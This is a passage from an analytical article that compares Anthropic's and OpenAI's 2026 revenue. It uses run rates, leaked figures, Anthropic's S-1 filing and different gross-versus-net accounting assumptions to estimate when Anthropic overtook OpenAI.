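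OpenAI's $70 billion figure in September supports Albergotti's warning about leaked numbers, since a $20 billion difference depended on a definition the first reports hadn't explained. But other leaks about these two companies have been accurate. The leaked description of Anthropic's formula matched its filing, and the $4.8 billion the press reported for its first-quarter revenue was close to the $4.73 billion in later documents. Leaks seem most reliable when they include an exact definition of what was measured, which Albergotti's own "up to $8 billion" lacks.

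Later in April, Albergotti said he would rather know how many tokens each company produced a day, how many of them customers paid for, and at what average price. Counts of paid tokens would avoid the accounting dispute, because the number of tokens sold through Amazon doesn't depend on who books the sale. Neither company published enough for that comparison.

Ramp, a finance startup that tracks AI spending by about 50,000 business customers, measured both companies the same way. In April, 34.4% of those customers used Anthropic's models and 32.3% used OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led, according to Clark's article in Low's copy. Both figures cover the same month, and neither depends on whether a company books its sales gross or net. But Ramp counted customers, so a business that spent $100 counted as much as one that spent $1 million. OpenAI objected that large companies don't pay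 for software by credit card. The figures also leave out consumers, who supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

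## What later quarterly results and Anthropic's IPO filing show about April

Anthropic published its quarterly revenue through June in its S-1 of 26 October 2026 and added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November. OpenAI hasn't published quarterly accounts, so its figures come from press reports. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, and each company's figures follow its own accounting.

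| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.585 (audited) | 13.07 (audited, leaked) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.731 (unaudited) | about 5.7 (leaked) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.555 (unaudited) | about 6.7 (leaked) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.956 (unaudited) | about 10 (leaked) |

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The accounts still deserve more trust than a run rate in a press release, because a company is liable to investors for false statements in a registration statement.

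OpenAI's quarterly figures are weaker evidence. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that OpenAI's leaked first-quarter figure may use different definitions from Anthropic's. But similar leaks about Anthropic proved accurate. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported the right number ten weeks before the S-1 confirmed it.

OpenAI's revenue exceeded Anthropic's by about $1 billion in the first quarter, but Anthropic led by nearly $5 billion in the second. The first-quarter result doesn't refute the April headlines, because Anthropic was bringing in much less in January than at the end of March.

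### Do Anthropic's run rates fit its revenue?

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. If the published figures were right, the revenue they imply should match what the company later recorded.

A run rate divided by 365 gives one day's sales. Joining the announced run rates with straight lines and adding up the daily sales from January to March gives about $4.0 billion, 15% less than the $4.73 billion Anthropic recorded. The gap is mainly due to the two-week lag in Anthropic's formula. Shifting the run rates two weeks earlier raises the total to $4.8 billion.

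The same method works for the later quarters, using reported run rates of $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. The calculation also requires an exact date for the $47 billion run rate, but Anthropic didn't give one. Its 28 May announcement said the run rate had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month", as Willison quoted it in the discussion below meetpateltech's post, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. Willison took this to mean early May, but this calculation uses 15 May.

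| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue implied by the run rates | Recorded revenue | Implied figure is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 2% |
| Second | $12.3 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% |
| Third | $17.1 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% |

First-quarter revenue is the best test of the April figure. The run rate on 6 April would have had to be about $28.7 billion to match recorded revenue exactly, with every other point unchanged. That differs little from the April figure, given that the method relies on straight lines and approximate dates. If the run rate had been $22 billion on Anthropic's own accounting, first-quarter revenue should have been about $4.3 billion, well below what the company recorded.

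This shows only that Anthropic calculated its run rate from real sales. It can't settle the dispute over gross and net revenue, because the S-1 accounts also count partner sales in full.

The fit is worst in the second quarter, and an earlier date in May makes it worse. Using 5 May makes the implied revenue 10% too high. Sales may have grown slowly in late May and June and then picked up again. Anthropic seems to have expected a slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company had told investors only that the run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July. The run rate may also have included some fees that never became recognized revenue.

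Even so, the April figure is very unlikely to have reflected one unusually strong month, because Anthropic's revenue from April to June came in at an annual rate of about $46 billion. That is about 50% higher than the run rate it announced on 6 April.

The customer counts in the prospectus also suggest lasting demand. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million during the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. One busy month affects these counts less than it affects the annualized count Anthropic gave in April. However, Anthropic relied heavily on two unnamed customers in 2025, when each supplied 12% of its revenue, according to 龙. That was about $550 million each.

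The same path puts Anthropic's revenue for March alone at roughly $2.3 billion, nearly half of its total for the quarter, while OpenAI said it was generating $2 billion a month. By each company's own accounting, OpenAI had more revenue in the first quarter as a whole but had probably fallen behind Anthropic by March.

### The second quarter on the same basis

Anthropic's second-quarter lead was large enough that none of the April corrections puts OpenAI ahead. The table applies those corrections to quarterly revenue, in billions of dollars.

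| Basis | Correction | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | none | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Both net | 6% to 10%, from Axios's source | 10.4 to 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Both net | 27%, the proportion in Dresser's memo | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Both gross | $8 billion a year, the most Albergotti's source suggested | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Both gross | 40%, the addition OpenAI used in September | 11.6 | 9.4 |

To match Anthropic on the gross basis, OpenAI would have had to add about $4.9 billion for the quarter, or 72% of its reported revenue. OpenAI comes out ahead only if Dresser's correction and a gross-up are both applied, which mixes the two bases.

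OpenAI's $6.7 billion is slightly low for this comparison because it includes no Azure payments from Microsoft after 27 April. Those payments would have added roughly $0.1 billion to $0.35 billion over the remaining nine weeks of the quarter, which is too little to change the ranking.

Anthropic also led in the third quarter, whether both companies' revenue is counted gross or net. On a gross basis, Anthropic had $17.0 billion and OpenAI about $14 billion. On a net basis, using Dresser's proportion, Anthropic had $12.4 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion.

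Anthropic took longer to pass OpenAI in twelve-month revenue. In the twelve months to the end of September, Anthropic recorded about $35 billion. OpenAI recorded less than $28 billion, assuming its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was no higher than its year-end run rate implied. In the twelve months to the end of June, the two companies' revenues were probably still close.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

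Because the lead changed hands between the two quarters on every basis, the crossing must have come in the spring. The run rates allow a closer estimate, with three assumptions:

- Anthropic's run rate rose in a straight line from $19 billion on 3 March to $30 billion on 6 April, and then to $47 billion on 15 May.
- OpenAI's run rate stayed between $24 billion and $25 billion on its own accounting.
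- The corrections were the same throughout these weeks.

The second column gives the run rate, on Anthropic's own accounting, at which it would have drawn level.

| Basis | Anthropic draws level at | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | $24 billion to $25 billion | 18 to 22 March |
| Both gross, if OpenAI's partners kept $2.2 billion a year | $26.2 billion to $27.2 billion | 25 to 28 March |
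| Both net, if Anthropic's partners kept 8% to 10% of its revenue | $26.1 billion to $27.8 billion | 25 to 30 March |
| Both gross, if OpenAI's partners kept $5.9 billion | $29.9 billion to $30.9 billion | 6 to 8 April |
| Both gross, if OpenAI's partners kept $8 billion | $32 billion to $33 billion | 11 to 13 April |
| Both net, if Anthropic's partners kept 27% | $32.7 billion to $34.1 billion | 12 to 15 April |

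The $2.2 billion figure comes from extending Microsoft's 2025 payments to April, and the $5.9 billion figure is the limit that follows from SemiAnalysis's model of Microsoft's business. With either figure, Anthropic passed OpenAI by about 8 April. With the full $8 billion, Anthropic passed OpenAI about a week after the headlines said it had.

Anthropic passed $32 billion on about 9 April if it reached $47 billion on 1 May, and on about 12 April if it reached $47 billion on 28 May, so the exact date in May matters little.

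The assumption about OpenAI matters more. If its run rate was $27 billion by 6 April and kept growing by 8% a month, adding the full $8 billion would delay the crossing to around 20 April. But OpenAI should then have had revenue of about $7.8 billion in the second quarter, far more than the $6.7 billion reported. Starting from $24 billion at the end of March, the same growth gives about $7 billion, which is close to the reported figure after adding back Microsoft's lost payments. OpenAI could instead have reached $27 billion and then stopped growing, but the $24 billion starting point looks more likely.

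All these dates are for published run rates, which are based on about a month of past sales. If both companies' figures lag by two weeks, Anthropic's daily sales overtook OpenAI's about two weeks before its run rate did. Even with the full $8 billion added to OpenAI's figure, that would have happened at the end of March. The estimate could easily be wrong by a week, but a narrow OpenAI lead in run rate on 6 April wouldn't prove that customers were still spending more on its models that day.

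By any of these estimates, the crossing came about four months or more before the August date in Epoch AI's forecast.

### What the filing reveals about cloud sales

The prospectus gives Anthropic's reasons for counting partner sales in full, but not enough detail about its partners to check those reasons. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing capacity or promote Claude. This warning is consistent with Anthropic's position that it sets the prices, but a partner that can see the prices could also help set them.

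EconoTimes reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts the share at more than 40% after the November amendment. It links to a 44% figure in the amended filing but doesn't say which period that figure covers. If it covers the first nine months, the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter.

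Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or how much it earns through each of them. It also hasn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to ask for this information, along with the number of tokens Anthropic processes and its revenue per token.

Without knowing the payments to partners, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its exact net revenue for 2026. For 2025, subtracting Reuters' estimate of $351 million for Amazon and Google gives net revenue of about $4.23 billion. If partners still kept 16 cents per dollar of sales in the second quarter of 2026 and handled 48% of revenue, net revenue that quarter was about $10.7 billion. Both assumptions could be wrong, particularly because the partners' terms may depend on how profitable Claude is to run.

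The filing doesn't show that the SEC has accepted Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Rijo explains that a company's first amendment to a filing usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. The SEC generally releases its letters to a company only after finishing its review, and no letters about Anthropic's partner sales seem to be public yet. Any such letters could show whether SEC staff asked Anthropic to explain why it considers itself the principal in those sales.

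Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors, as well as its own staff, that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. A few months later, OpenAI gave investors a figure calculated by Anthropic's method.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI shared its grossed-up run rate of $70 billion with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Axios and other outlets reported the figure in September without explaining how it was calculated. On 8 October Mills gave the usual figure of $50 billion, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported it the next day.

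Comparing $70 billion with OpenAI's earlier run rates therefore made its growth look much faster than it was. This reversed the April problem, because OpenAI's number was now the one that included partner sales.

OpenAI's September figure helps judge Albergotti's $8 billion. Grossing up added $20 billion in September, or 40% of OpenAI's own figure, while Albergotti's $8 billion added 33% to $24 billion in April. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the Microsoft contract changed in between, so grossing up meant adding 80% of Azure sales in April and all of them in September.

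If the $8 billion figure was right in April, Azure customers accounted for $10 billion of the $32 billion being spent on OpenAI's models, or 31%. In September, partner sales were at most $20 billion out of $70 billion, or 29%, if OpenAI's $50 billion included none of them. Because the two shares are similar, the $8 billion figure looks more believable than it did from Microsoft's 2025 payments alone.

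However, by September OpenAI could also sell through Amazon and other cloud companies, and the reports don't divide the $20 billion between Azure and these newer partners. Suppose Azure's share of spending on OpenAI's models, excluding sales through the newer partners, was the same in April as in September. Azure would then have had to account for about $17 billion of the $20 billion for OpenAI's April figure to have been missing the $6 billion it needed to match Anthropic's. If Azure accounted for only half, OpenAI's April figure was missing about $3.7 billion, and OpenAI was still behind.

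The newer partners seem unlikely to have supplied so little. Dresser had called demand through Amazon "staggering" in April, and Amazon then had months to turn that demand into sales. But she was promoting the partnership, and large companies can be slow to move their spending, so Azure may still have supplied most of the $20 billion.

OpenAI was also growing quickly again by then, with revenue up about 49% from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than Anthropic's 47%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors had spotted this slowdown in the original S-1, where Anthropic described third-quarter revenue only as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024.

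Some people suspected that Anthropic used that odd description to hide a bad quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it's more likely that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts, and the amendment a week later supports this. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth partly on unpopular Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

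Anthropic's latest run rate is about $81 billion, as of 31 October. OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune. On a gross basis, adding 40% to OpenAI's figure for partner sales, as OpenAI did in September, gives $70 billion, which puts Anthropic about $11 billion ahead. On a net basis, subtracting 8% to 10% from Anthropic's figure leaves $73 billion to $75 billion, which puts it more than $20 billion ahead. Anthropic's figure is also a month older than OpenAI's.
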